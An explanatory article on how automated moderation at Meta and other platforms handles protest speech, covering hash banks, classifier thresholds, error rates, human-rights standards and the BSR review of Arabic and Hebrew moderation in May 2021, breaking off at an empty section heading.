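# Automated moderation of political speech during protests and unrest

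## What is automated moderation, and by what standard can it be judged?

Automated moderation is the use of software to find posts or accounts that seem to break an online platform's rules and to act on them, with or without a human check. Large platforms rely on it because no workforce could review everything their users post. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), people post billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every day. Meta, which owns both platforms, removes millions, mostly by machine and often before anyone has seen them. The tools that remove spam and nudity also screen protesters' chants, calls to gather and footage of the police.

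Most of the public evidence concerns Meta. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) attributes this to an enormous number of leaks, the company's own explanations of its tools, and disclosures in cases before the Oversight Board, the Meta-funded body that reviews selected moderation decisions.

### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a student films a demonstration in her capital city. In the 20-second clip, a crowd chants "Death to the General", meaning the country's ruler, while a man lies bleeding on the pavement. She posts it to Facebook with the chant as a caption, a hashtag naming the square, and the time of the next evening's gathering.

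Software first checks whether the video is a copy of something the company has already removed. It turns the video into a hash, a string of characters that works as a digital fingerprint, and compares this with a matching bank, a store of fingerprints of removed images and videos. Meta typically removes exact and near-identical copies, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which European Union law requires. A hash doesn't show why someone posted a video, so if a supporter of the police posted the same footage last night to gloat, and Meta added its hash to the bank, the student's copy can be removed too.

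Automated moderation can also use word lists. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) distinguishes AI tools, which look for patterns, from simple rule-based ones, which can flag any post containing a certain word. A list might well include "Death to" or the name of a banned group that shares a word with the name of the square.

Next a classifier, trained on posts that human reviewers have labelled, scores how likely the post is to break a given rule. A high score means that the post resembles earlier violations, not that anyone is in danger. The system acts automatically when the score exceeds a set level, called the confidence threshold. Suppose the post scores 0.88 for incitement on a scale from 0 to 1. If the threshold is 0.95 for automatic removal and 0.70 for human review, the post goes to a person. If the removal threshold is 0.85, the system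 removes the post. (These numbers are invented, but Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers with this two-step arrangement.) Companies also change thresholds in a crisis. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the thresholds of several classifiers for posts from Israel and Gaza, and it had not restored them by 11 December, according to the Oversight Board's late-2023 decision *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*.

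If the post reaches the human queue, Meta (2024) ranks it by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge is supposed to judge it, and can pass a difficult case to specialists. The verdict later becomes training data, so a reviewer's misreading of the chant may raise the scores of other people's clips.

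How often a person takes part in a removal depends heavily on the rule being enforced. In the European Union in the first half of 2025, Meta made 81 per cent of its removals of ordinary Facebook posts automatically. The share was 11 per cent under the rule on violence and incitement, and 71 per cent under the rule on dangerous individuals and organisations, which bans certain groups and some or all speech in their favour. The student's post could fall under either rule, so her chance of a human reader depends on which one Meta applies.

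If Meta removes the clip, she receives a notice. For a first violation of many policies, the notice names the policy and offers an appeal, and the user can also clear the strike (a penalty on the account's record) with a short educational exercise, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*. Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024) lists the penalties on Facebook: the first strike brings a warning, and the second to sixth take away particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from posting anything for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for a week, and the tenth for thirty days. Breaches of the more severe policies carry heavier penalties. Even a first strike under the dangerous organisations rule can take away live video, which is a serious loss to someone filming a march. Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025) explains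 that strikes expire after a year, and that Meta may count several removals as one strike if it made them together without separate notices.

An appeal asks Meta to review its decision. If Meta agrees that the post followed its rules, it restores the post and cancels the strike. In the European Union, Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a user's complaint in the first half of 2025. Meta is changing who or what reviews appeals. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it announced a phased move to newer AI systems, with people keeping the most consequential decisions. It included the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts among these, but did not list appeals over single posts.

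A platform can also act against the student without removing her post. It can demote the post, which leaves it up but shows it to fewer people, and she may never learn of it. BSR, a consultancy that reviewed Meta's conduct during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Palestine for the company, reported that Meta told users when it had made their accounts harder to find by search, but not when it had placed their posts lower in other people's feeds. A platform can hide a comment, so that its author still sees it but other readers don't, or see it only after an extra click. It can block a hashtag, which leaves every post in place but closes the search page where strangers would have found them. Meta blocked #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, in May 2021 after a worker copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. A platform can also suspend the student's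 account, and she then loses her audience and her older footage.

### What counts as a mistake

Calling any of these outcomes an error requires a standard for which posts should be removed. Under such a standard, every decision to remove or keep a post falls into one of four categories.

| | The standard forbids the post | The standard allows the post |
|---|---|---|
| The system removes it | Correct removal | Wrongful removal (false positive) |
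| The system leaves it up | Missed violation (false negative) | Correctly left up |

Precision is the share of removals that were correct, or the top-left box divided by the whole top row. Kayyali pairs it with recall, the share of all forbidden posts that the system caught, which is the same box divided by the whole left-hand column. Lowering the confidence threshold moves both forbidden and permitted posts from the bottom row to the top. A pattern of wrongful removals is usually called over-enforcement, and a pattern of missed violations is called under-enforcement. Both can happen at once, as BSR found on the same platforms in the same weeks of May 2021.

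Meta began publishing a global precision figure in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that about one removal in ten was wrong, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put average precision by the middle of 2026 at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram. These averages are a poor guide to how well the software handles protest speech. Spam and nudity alone made up 58 per cent of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the European Union in the first half of 2025. If the worldwide mix is similar, the software could do badly on political chants without much effect on the average. The measure also covers only removals, so it leaves out demoted clips and blocked hashtags. Finally, an average can hide a short burst of errors, and a protest may last no longer than the burst. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026)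 disclosed that a bug had more than doubled wrongful removals for "a very brief period" of a quarter in which the company's rate of mistakes was otherwise steady.

An average can hide large differences between languages. Meta publishes the share of automatically removed Facebook posts that it later restored, which ranged from 5.9 per cent for Slovenian to 24.7 per cent for Maltese in the first half of 2025. This share is a rough proxy for wrongful removals, as Meta points out, because some restored posts did break the rules and some wrongly removed posts are never restored. The breakdown covers only official languages of the European Union, which leaves out Arabic, Persian and Burmese.

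Missed violations are even harder to count, because someone would have to search everything that stayed up. BSR, which had access to internal data, found that Meta had no specific metric for them. There was also no figure for how much violating material existed in Israel and Palestine, so there was no "ground truth" for how much the company should have removed. The standard for correctness throughout was Meta's own rules.

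### The human rights standard

The main alternative to a company's rulebook is international human rights law, especially the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty that binds the states that have joined it. Three of its articles matter for protest.

Article 19 protects opinion absolutely and expression very widely. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explains in *General comment No. 34* (2011) that the article covers political argument, online speech and even "deeply offensive" expression. Article 20, by contrast, requires states to prohibit propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Article 21 protects peaceful assembly. The Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* extends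 this right to spreading word of a coming event, messages between participants and broadcasting from the scene. The student's clip and her note of the time of tomorrow's gathering therefore come under Article 21 as well as Article 19. She keeps the protection of Article 21 even if others in the crowd commit isolated acts of violence.

A state may limit expression only if it can prove that the limit passes a three-part test. First, the limit must rest on a public rule that is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it and that doesn't give unlimited discretion to whoever enforces it. Second, it must serve an aim from a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Third, it must be necessary and proportionate, which means it must be the least intrusive measure that would achieve the aim. For this third part, the UN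 Human Rights Committee requires the state to show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

The United Nations developed the Rabat Plan of Action to help determine when speech becomes incitement. The advocacy group Human Rights Myanmar, which used the plan in a 2026 study of hate speech on Facebook, lists its six factors: the social and political context, the speaker's position and influence, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the words, how far they spread, and how likely and imminent the harm is. The same words can therefore be incitement in one setting but not in another. A word list cannot apply this test, and a classifier given only the post has little information about most of the factors.

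"Death to the General" does not trigger the duty to prohibit under Article 20, because a ruler is not a national, racial or religious group. (It might if the crowd were chanting the same words about an ethnic minority.) The three-part test still applies. Heads of state are legitimately open to criticism and political opposition, and the UN Human Rights Committee does not accept insult to a public figure as a sufficient reason for a penalty. Protecting the General's life is a legitimate aim, so the question is whether removing the post is necessary. The Rabat factors belong to the law on hatred, but they help here by analogy. The speaker is a student with no following to command, in a crowd chanting at a guarded palace. The words express a wish and give no instruction, and nobody has any evident means of carrying it out. There is no direct and immediate connection to a threat, so the post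 should stay up. If the speaker were a militia commander and the post included the route of the General's motorcade, it should come down, even though the slogan would be the same. The blood on the pavement is a separate issue, for which a warning screen may be enough.

All this law addresses governments, not companies such as Meta. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out what companies owe to people whose rights they affect. In Human Rights Myanmar's summary, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm, look for foreseeable risks, act to reduce them and check whether its response works. It should also account publicly for what it does and help to repair the damage. The Principles call for heightened care in armed conflict, because mistakes do more harm there. For a platform, BSR took this to include knowing how the conflict plays out on its own services and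 which groups are most exposed. These responsibilities are not in themselves legal duties. Meta has adopted them in its human rights policy, and the Oversight Board uses the three-part test to interpret that commitment, while allowing that the rights may apply differently to a company than to a state.

### Correct by the rule, wrong by the law

The Board's 2023 decision on a hostage video shows how far the two standards can diverge. About a week after the October 7 attack, a Facebook user posted footage of a woman begging her kidnappers for her life, and urged people to watch it to understand what had happened. Meta's systems removed the post automatically because a copy of the footage was in a matching bank. The company's rule banned images of visible victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, even in posts that condemned the attack. The Oversight Board agreed that the removal followed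 the rule, and accepted the blanket ban as a reasonable first response, since such videos can degrade hostages and serve their captors. But it overturned the removal because families had begun to share the footage to plead for the hostages, and Meta had been too slow to make an exception for them.

The software in that case applied the policy correctly, so it made no rule error. The error was one of rights, and a more accurate matching bank would not have prevented it. The Board also applied the test to the lesser measures. It viewed the ban more favorably because Meta had withheld strikes, and it objected when the company restored the video but barred it from recommendations.

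Platform rules tend to restrict more political speech than human rights law does. Human Rights Myanmar notes that Facebook's rules on hateful conduct are broader than international law and allow the company to remove some posts that the law protects. In a hypothetical case where the rules forbid everything the law would restrict and some protected speech too, 91 of 100 removals might be correct under the rules, but 20 of those 91 might be of speech that the law protects. The software's precision would then be 91 per cent by the platform's standard and 71 per cent by the law's. The count of missed violations would also be lower by the law's standard, because the law requires fewer removals. An error rate therefore means little unless the standard behind it is stated.

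Protests make both standards harder to meet. The volume of cases can jump within days. BSR reported that in May 2021 it rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and that Meta did not have enough Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking reviewers to cope. Crowds coin slogans that are missing from classifiers' training data, and the footage that best documents an abuse is often the most graphic. Governments are also parties to the dispute, and they can report posts and send removal orders. Meta received 1,965 such orders about Facebook content from European Union states in the first half of 2025. It checks the content named in an order against its own rules first, and only then against the law. If the General's interior ministry complains about the student's clip, Meta may well remove it worldwide for breaking a Facebook rule, without considering whether the ministry had a legal case.

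## How does software come to remove lawful protest speech?

Most posts break no rule, even during unrest, so a classifier that seems accurate can still remove more permitted speech than forbidden speech. In a hypothetical example, people publish 1,000,000 posts on a platform in one day, and 10,000 of them break its rule on incitement. With a high confidence threshold, the classifier catches 60 per cent of the violations (6,000 posts) and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the other posts (1,980). With a low threshold, it catches 90 per cent of the violations (9,000) and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other posts (29,700).

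| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct removals | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Missed violations | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 1,980 | 29,700 |
| Precision | about 75% | about 23% |

A 3 per cent error rate, applied to 990,000 permitted posts, removes 29,700 of them. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 3,000 more violations but also takes down 27,720 more permitted posts, or about nine for each extra violation. Whether the lower threshold is worth using depends on how harmful the violations are, since a call to burn down a neighbourhood does more harm than an insult.

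Data from the social network Bluesky show the same tension. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, drew 1,000 posts at random and judged 27 of them to be violations. Bluesky's own system had caught only 12 per cent of the violations, but all its flags were correct. Four large AI models, given the written policy, caught 58 to 67 per cent, but only 31 to 55 per cent of their flags were correct. On another set, in which 84 per cent of the posts were violations, 87 or 88 per cent of the same models' flags were correct. Much of that difference comes from how common violations were. Twenty-seven violations are too few for exact rates, and many of Bluesky's labels concern pornography and graphic images, so the numbers don't transfer directly to protest chants. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) also found a cautious system,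 which caught 22 per cent of violations and was correct in 84 per cent of its flags.

Suppose the invented platform uses both thresholds, and people review the posts that score between them. On an ordinary day they have 30,720 posts to review, which they can just manage. If a coup then multiplies posting by ten and the error rates stay the same, the same reviewers have 307,200 posts to review and can reach only a tenth of them. The company can leave the other 276,480 up and miss 27,000 violations, or remove them unread and lose 249,480 permitted posts. Lowering thresholds in a crisis, as Meta did in October 2023, is a step towards the second choice. Violations may become more common in a riot, which raises precision, but the number of wrongful removals barely changes because nearly all posts are still permitted. More reviewers would help, but they need to know the right language, and no company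 can recruit and train them overnight. BSR advised Meta to work out in advance how many Arabic and Hebrew reviewers it needed on standby.

### New slogans, old training data

That calculation kept the error rates fixed. In a real upheaval they would probably change too, because people start writing things that the classifier's training data did not contain. Engineers call this distribution shift. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 90 of every 100 posts it scores at 0.9 break the rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, reports that calibration degrades faster than accuracy when conditions change. A threshold of 0.95 that made sense before the unrest may therefore have a quite different effect during it.

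Sometimes only the share of violations changes, while violations and permitted posts each look as they did before. Multiplying the odds behind every score by the new odds that a random post is a violation, divided by the old odds, then corrects the scores. Suppose developers trained a classifier on a set in which half the posts were violations, and it now runs where one post in a hundred is. The old odds were 1 to 1 and the new odds are 1 to 99. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which the correction reduces to 1 to 11, so a post with that score has about an 8 per cent chance of breaking the rule.

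According to the survey, as few as 50 newly labelled examples can restore most of the lost calibration. Incitement may need more. If one post in a hundred is a violation, a random sample of 200 posts would contain about two, far too few to estimate a rate.

The correction also doesn't help when the words are new. In *Hatevolution* (2025), Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 English sentences with a recent coinage that kept the meaning. Six of 20 models classified the two versions differently in more than a tenth of the pairs. The researchers also tested the models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most were worse at recognising hateful posts from later years and better at recognising harmless ones, so distribution shift can cause missed violations as easily as wrongful removals. High scores on the usual hate speech tests did not reliably predict which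 models would stay accurate as language changed. All the models tested were of GPT-4o's generation or older. The closest evidence on the effect of big news events comes from a related task, sorting posts by sentiment. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) recorded accuracy drops of up to 23.4 per cent on posts about Covid-19 and 15.6 per cent on posts about an election.

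The obvious remedy is to label recent posts and retrain. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) updated a toxicity classifier with 800 recent comments, mainly ones the model was unsure of or likely to get wrong. On a difficult set of hate speech examples, the share of hateful comments it caught rose from 71 to 85 per cent, but their figures imply that wrongly flagged comments also rose, from about 28 to 32 per cent of the whole set. Reviewers would also have to label those 800 comments correctly in the first days of a crisis, when they are busiest. And a company may not notice that it needs to retrain. In another of the team's tests, attacks on identity groups became more common while the overall measure of change in wording stayed far below its alarm level.

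A classifier's scores can also be less well calibrated on posts that mention certain groups. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a classifier on English news comments. Its scores were off by 1.3 percentage points overall, but by 7 points on comments that mentioned Muslims and 14 on those that mentioned Jews, usually because it was overconfident. Posts about political conflict often name nations and faiths, so classifiers are probably overconfident about protest speech too.

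Sending doubtful posts to human reviewers catches few of these errors, because the model's scores for those posts don't indicate doubt. When Surana set aside the least confident 30 per cent of predictions, the overall error rate fell from 5.35 to 0.75 per cent, but the rate for comments mentioning white people was still 11 points higher than for comments that named no group. One standard fairness correction, which gives rare groups more weight in training, made the problem worse among the highest scores, at which a platform removes posts without human review. It scored between 2.5 and 4.3 per cent of harmless comments about white people, Muslims or gay people above 0.99, while the ordinary model scored none of them that high.

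### Dialects and missing classifiers

Shortages of training data are worst outside English. Arabic has a formal standard variety and dozens of spoken dialects, and the same word can be more insulting in one country than in another. Haj Ahmed, Yew and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of *za'ran*, "thugs", which is a strong insult in Lebanon and a weaker one in Syria. *Shabbiha*, a word for pro-government militias, is loaded in Syria but may mean little to a Lebanese reader. The only public hate speech dataset they knew of for the Levant, the region that includes Syria, Jordan, Lebanon and Palestine, came largely from searches for Lebanese politicians and events. One politician, Gebran Bassil, appears in it more than 1,000 times. A classifier trained on this data is poorly suited to judging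 posts about a march in Ramallah.

BSR judged that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects in 2021. The dialect is less common, and the training labels came from reviewers who may not have understood it, so the software would have learned their mistakes. BSR gave no measured error rate.

A newer experiment suggests that dialect itself is not a major obstacle, given suitable data. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) collected 24,051 labelled prompts in formal Arabic and five dialects, and used most of the prompts to train a model that had already processed about a billion tweets in dialect. On a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, the model's scores for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones were 0.97 for Palestinian, 0.96 for formal Arabic and 0.85 for Moroccan. Its scores for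 identifying the type of harm were lower, at 0.84 for Palestinian, 0.91 for formal Arabic and 0.69 for Moroccan. The type matters on a platform such as Facebook because it determines the penalty. The experiment does not measure how often the model would mistake an angry political post for hatred, since annotators wrote the prompts for the study and the hate speech category contains no safe examples.

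Building a separate model for each dialect is not a sure remedy. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, a 2026 study of sexism detection in Arabic, a model adapted to Moroccan Arabic beat a related model on all three test sets, but its lead was not consistently largest on the Moroccan one. The study also warns that models with similar overall scores can make opposite errors. One might flag religious discussion of modesty, while others miss sexism phrased as advice or praise.

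Many users also switch between languages or dialects within a post. Zaghouani and colleagues note that people can do this deliberately to get around safety filters, so software that handles mixed language poorly also misses real violations. Some developers who lack training text in a language use machine translations, which can keep the dictionary meaning of a phrase but lose the tone that made it a joke or a prayer. The Oversight Board questioned whether a model trained mainly on machine-translated English could follow humour or cultural references in Amharic, which tens of millions of people speak in Ethiopia.

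Platforms miss more violations in a language that has no classifier. In May 2021 Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew, and BSR found more wrongful removals per user in Arabic and more missed violations in Hebrew. A Hebrew classifier would catch some of those violations but would also remove some posts wrongly. Raising the removal threshold for a dialect that the software handles badly would protect its speakers' posts but leave the speakers more exposed to abuse in that dialect. Better routing of posts to reviewers who know the dialect, which BSR also recommended, avoids adding to either kind of error but requires enough of those reviewers.

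### Quotation, anger and jokes

Some errors persist even in English, the language with the most data, because models can confuse what philosophers call use and mention. "They are vermin" uses an insult, while "the minister called us vermin" only mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on replies to hateful statements, many of which repeat the phrase they reject. In a small sample, Perspective, a widely used scoring tool, flagged 20 per cent of the replies as toxic, and GPT-4 flagged 9 per cent as hate speech. When the researchers added replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the replies in which it had confused mention with use, and under 5 per cent of the rest. This is consistent with the confusion causing the wrongful flags, though harder texts might cause both errors.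 Prompts that taught the distinction reduced the mistakes.

Angry speech is also at risk. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) found that language models often misclassified political speech against sexism, sometimes as sexism itself, especially when it was emotional or sarcastic. The models were often overconfident in these errors. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the automatic filter on the streaming site Twitch, found profanity in nearly 73 per cent of the wrongly flagged posts from one dataset. Swearing is common throughout that dataset, so the figure doesn't prove that it caused the errors, but it fits the auditors' view that the filter relied too heavily on profanity.

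Moderation software can flag reports of violence because they contain violent words. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that violence was the reason for 81.5 per cent of the content that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, and that much of that content was historical, educational or news material. Such a tool could also flag an account of a police shooting.

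Lawful protest speech is sometimes removed because of a single word. Meta removed a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot", because "cowardly" counted as a negative claim about character. The Oversight Board reversed the decision. The Board later persuaded Meta to let users explain themselves when they appeal. In February 2024, more than seven million people appealed against hate speech removals, and eight in ten used the new option. A third of those said they had been joking, and a fifth said they wanted to raise awareness. These shares are not error rates, because users have an obvious motive to give such explanations.

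A platform can exempt quotation, satire and condemnation, but then anyone who wants to spread a slur can put it in quotation marks. Better use of context would help with both wrongful removals and missed violations. Meta's systems missed a Polish post about "curtains that hang themselves", which showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and was encouraging suicide. Software that could recognise what that post meant might also recognise a joke, which is much of the appeal of language-model reviewers.

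### Lists of words and organisations

A simple word list, unlike a classifier, has no threshold to adjust. Suppose that a banned group shares its name with a city square, and that 50,000 posts about a rally contain the name but only 200 of them praise the group. A rule that removes every match would be right 0.4 per cent of the time. Meta's blocking of #AlAqsa was a mistake of this type. BSR recommended that a Meta employee approve any term that a contractor wants to add, and that the company check the quality of new entries. During those checks, a hashtag that people are using to organise attacks stays searchable. Sending matches to reviewers would spare most of the rally posts, but it would add to a queue that is already too long.

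Lists of designated organisations raise a harder problem, because even perfect matching would not solve it. Governments' terrorism lists, which shape Meta's own, focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. One such group, Hamas, also governed Gaza. At the time of the review, Meta's rule had no exception for praising how a designated group governed, so a resident who praised the authorities for repairing a road could break the rule. BSR suggested that Meta consider limiting the rule to supporting or representing a group. That would allow much more political comment, but also praise of a group's attacks unless another rule covered it. BSR separately raised the idea of a rule against glorifying violence, which could cover some of that praise.

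Enforcement against a listed group can also affect people who have only incidental contact with it. In May 2021 WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, correctly acted against groups linked to terrorist organisations, but it also disabled the accounts of some journalists and academics, who may have joined the groups to follow events. WhatsApp restored the accounts once it learned of the error. Checking each member before acting would prevent such mistakes, but it would also let real organisers keep their accounts for longer.

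### One mistake, many copies

Software that matches posts against a bank of banned images can repeat one person's error thousands of times. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a comment with a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. Meta removed it sixteen months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) attributes the removal to a human reviewer who had mistakenly added the image to a bank for criminal organisations. The software can scan old posts as well as new uploads, which is how it found a comment that only three people had viewed.

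Under Meta's safeguards, two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image entered this type of bank, and an alarm was supposed to go off if many appeals succeeded. The alarm went off, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board took up the case. By then 215 people had appealed and 210 had won. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank. The user in this case lost the appeal because a reviewer decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, on violence and incitement. The total number of removals has not been made public because Meta barred the Board from publishing it.

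An error like this may affect more than one company. Meta also takes part in a hash database that several companies share through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, as the digital rights group CDT (2022) noted in its comment on the case. The cartoon was probably only in Meta's own bank, but a wrong entry in a shared database could lead to removals on any platform that acts on it automatically.

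Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in 2023, describes several fixes. One is a "circuit breaker" that pauses the removal of an image after a small number of successful appeals, provided that a large enough share of appeals succeed. Another is an "ignore" bank of images that software should leave alone. For some banks, staff take out images with a high rate of appeals within 48 hours, though a demonstration may be over by then. If appeals over a real execution video succeeded by mistake, the pause would also let copies of it circulate. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, saying that figures for one part of a larger system could mislead. Without those rates, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the fixes work.

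None of them deals with captions, which matter once a rule allows the same footage for some purposes and not for others. Meta's ban on the October 2023 hostage footage at first had no exception for condemnation, so no caption could have kept a post up. Around 20 October Meta began to allow footage shared to condemn the kidnappings or report on them. According to the Oversight Board, Meta at first limited this exception to accounts whose posts were guaranteed extra human review, partly because it was unsure it had enough reviewers, and on 16 November extended it to new posts from all accounts. Having a person read each caption also gives up the speed that makes a bank useful against attackers' propaganda.

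### From posts to accounts

When a wrongful removal brings a strike, it can also restrict what the user posts later. In the invented example, the low threshold removes 3 per cent of permitted posts. A bystander who publishes ten such posts in a month can expect 0.3 wrongful removals, while an organiser who publishes 250 can expect seven or eight. If each brought a strike, that would be enough on Facebook to stop her from posting for a day or more. At the high threshold, she could expect 0.5 wrongful removals. Real errors are less evenly spread, because a classifier that misjudges a slogan tends to misjudge it every time, so the people who repeat it most get the most strikes.

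BSR identified false strikes as a key problem in May 2021. The strikes made users' accounts and posts less visible, and they stayed on the record of anyone who didn't appeal. Meta can withhold strikes when software alone has made the decision, as it did after 7 October 2023 for posts removed because they matched content in its banks. The drawback is that someone who uploads the same execution video twenty times keeps their account. BSR proposed a narrower change to the rule on dangerous organisations, under which the penalty would depend on who the group is and whether the user praised, supported or represented it.

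Software can also penalise an account that has broken no rule about what people may say. Spam and bot detection relies largely on behaviour, such as many accounts posting the same text within minutes, new accounts posting at high speed, or one link being posted widely. Protest organisers ask their supporters to post in much the same way. How often this software suspends real activists is less well documented than the errors of classifiers and matching banks.

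According to BSR, Meta reduced the visibility of repeatedly reshared posts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, whatever they contained, to lower the risk of violence offline. Footage of a police raid would have lost reach along with false rumours. BSR listed the measure as one possible reason users felt that fewer people were seeing their posts.

A platform could require some sign of deception before it suspends accounts for acting together, such as evidence that one hidden operator runs them all. Genuine campaigners would usually avoid suspension under this rule, but a government troll network that gave each account its own device and history would also avoid it for a while.

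## What happened to Palestinian and other Arabic speech?

On 10 May 2021, after Israeli forces raided the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, the armed wing of Hamas gave Israel until 6 p.m. to withdraw its soldiers from the mosque and from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood where Palestinian families faced eviction. Al Jazeera's Arabic page reported the ultimatum. A Facebook user in Egypt with more than 15,000 followers shared Al Jazeera's post and added one Arabic word, "Ooh". Facebook removed the user's post but left Al Jazeera's up.

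The Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post*, a decision of September 2021, describes how Facebook removed one user's post. Another user reported the post as terrorism, and an Arabic-speaking moderator in North Africa found that it broke the rule on dangerous organisations. When the user who shared it appealed, a routing error sent the post to a reviewer in Southeast Asia who spoke no Arabic and upheld the removal using a machine translation. The user who shared it could not post for three days or use live video or advertising for thirty. Facebook could not explain either reviewer's decision because it did not require moderators to record their reasons.

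Human reviewers made both mistakes, but the rule made them likely. At the time, Facebook treated a quotation from a banned group as support unless the user made another purpose explicit, and "Ooh" does not do that. Al Jazeera's page was also in "cross-check", a programme that gives some high-profile accounts extra review to prevent mistakes. People who shared the page's posts did not get that extra review. The Board held that they have as much right to repost the news as an outlet has to publish it, and that removing one copy of a widely reported threat had not made anyone safer.

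Facebook restored the post once the Board took up the case. A single post could not show whether Arabic speakers faced more of these errors than others, so the Board called for an independent examination of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, including the use of automation. Meta was already planning a review and commissioned BSR to do it.

### What BSR could establish about May 2021

BSR worked from September 2021 to April 2022 and published its findings in September 2022. It interviewed Meta's staff and affected people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere, examined individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed internal data on decisions by software and reviewers.

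BSR's finding that Arabic speakers suffered more wrongful removals per user than Hebrew speakers adjusts for the sizes of the two populations, but not for how much each group posted or how often each broke the rules. Suppose there are a million speakers of each language, and the software wrongly removes 1 per cent of permitted posts in both. If each Arabic speaker publishes ten permitted posts about the conflict and each Hebrew speaker publishes five, the software wrongly removes 100,000 Arabic posts and 50,000 Hebrew ones. Arabic speakers then suffer twice as many errors per person, although the software is equally accurate in both languages.

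BSR cautiously concluded that the system may have been less precise in Arabic than in Hebrew. Hebrew is fairly standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so reviewers of Hebrew posts were very likely to understand both the words and the context. Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who did not know the dialect.

The software was also much more likely to detect possible violations in Arabic before anyone reported them. A system that finds more real violations will also have a higher detection rate, so this alone doesn't prove that the software made more mistakes. BSR attributed much of the gap to the hostile speech classifier, which existed only for Arabic, and to rules that reflect American law on terrorist organisations.

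The Board had asked whether Meta applied its rules without bias but had not defined bias. BSR distinguished intentional bias, in which a company deliberately treats some people differently, from unintentional bias, in which neutral-looking rules and processes affect some people more than others. It found no evidence of intentional bias but several instances of unintentional bias. Palestinians were more likely to break the rule on dangerous organisations because Hamas governed Gaza and some political candidates had links to listed groups. The penalties under that rule were also unusually severe. Civil society groups told BSR that some violent Israeli extremist groups were missing from Meta's list, and BSR thought this might amount to discrimination.

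Meta also made mistakes that hurt Israelis. It wrongly removed posts from Israeli accounts and wrongly restricted some of the accounts. It left up posts that incited violence against Israelis and posts that praised Hamas, including some by Palestinian political authorities. Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the fighting, which made it worse at catching violations in Hebrew. People BSR interviewed said right-wing Israelis used WhatsApp to organise attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis and on journalists. Groups that monitor antisemitism had recorded posts that broke Meta's rules and stayed up, but BSR could not verify their data. Meta's records could not show whether antisemitism had increased, because the company sorted hate speech by severity and did not record whom it attacked.

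Some of Meta's crisis measures required careful reading at a time when its reviewers could not keep up with the surge in cases. On 23 April Meta declared Jerusalem a "temporary high-risk location", and on 13 May it extended this status to all of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. In places with this status, Meta more strictly enforces its rule on veiled threats, which are coded statements that reviewers can judge only if they know the context well.

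Blocking the #AlAqsa hashtag did more damage than an ordinary mistake in a word list because of its timing. Users reported the block on 11 May, four days after Israeli police had entered Al-Aqsa mosque during prayers, and Meta explained the cause the next day. Other losses of reach were not specific to Palestine. On 5 and 6 May, a worldwide fault stopped people from posting Instagram stories that reshared other posts. Someone in Sheikh Jarrah whose story failed to appear could not tell whether the cause was this fault or a penalty.

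BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and right to equal treatment. It did not publish the error rates behind this conclusion, explaining that Meta's data did not meet the standard for formal disclosure and that its own work was not an audit. The review is therefore good evidence that a disparity existed and that certain causes probably contributed to it, but it does not show its size.

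### The lowered thresholds of October 2023

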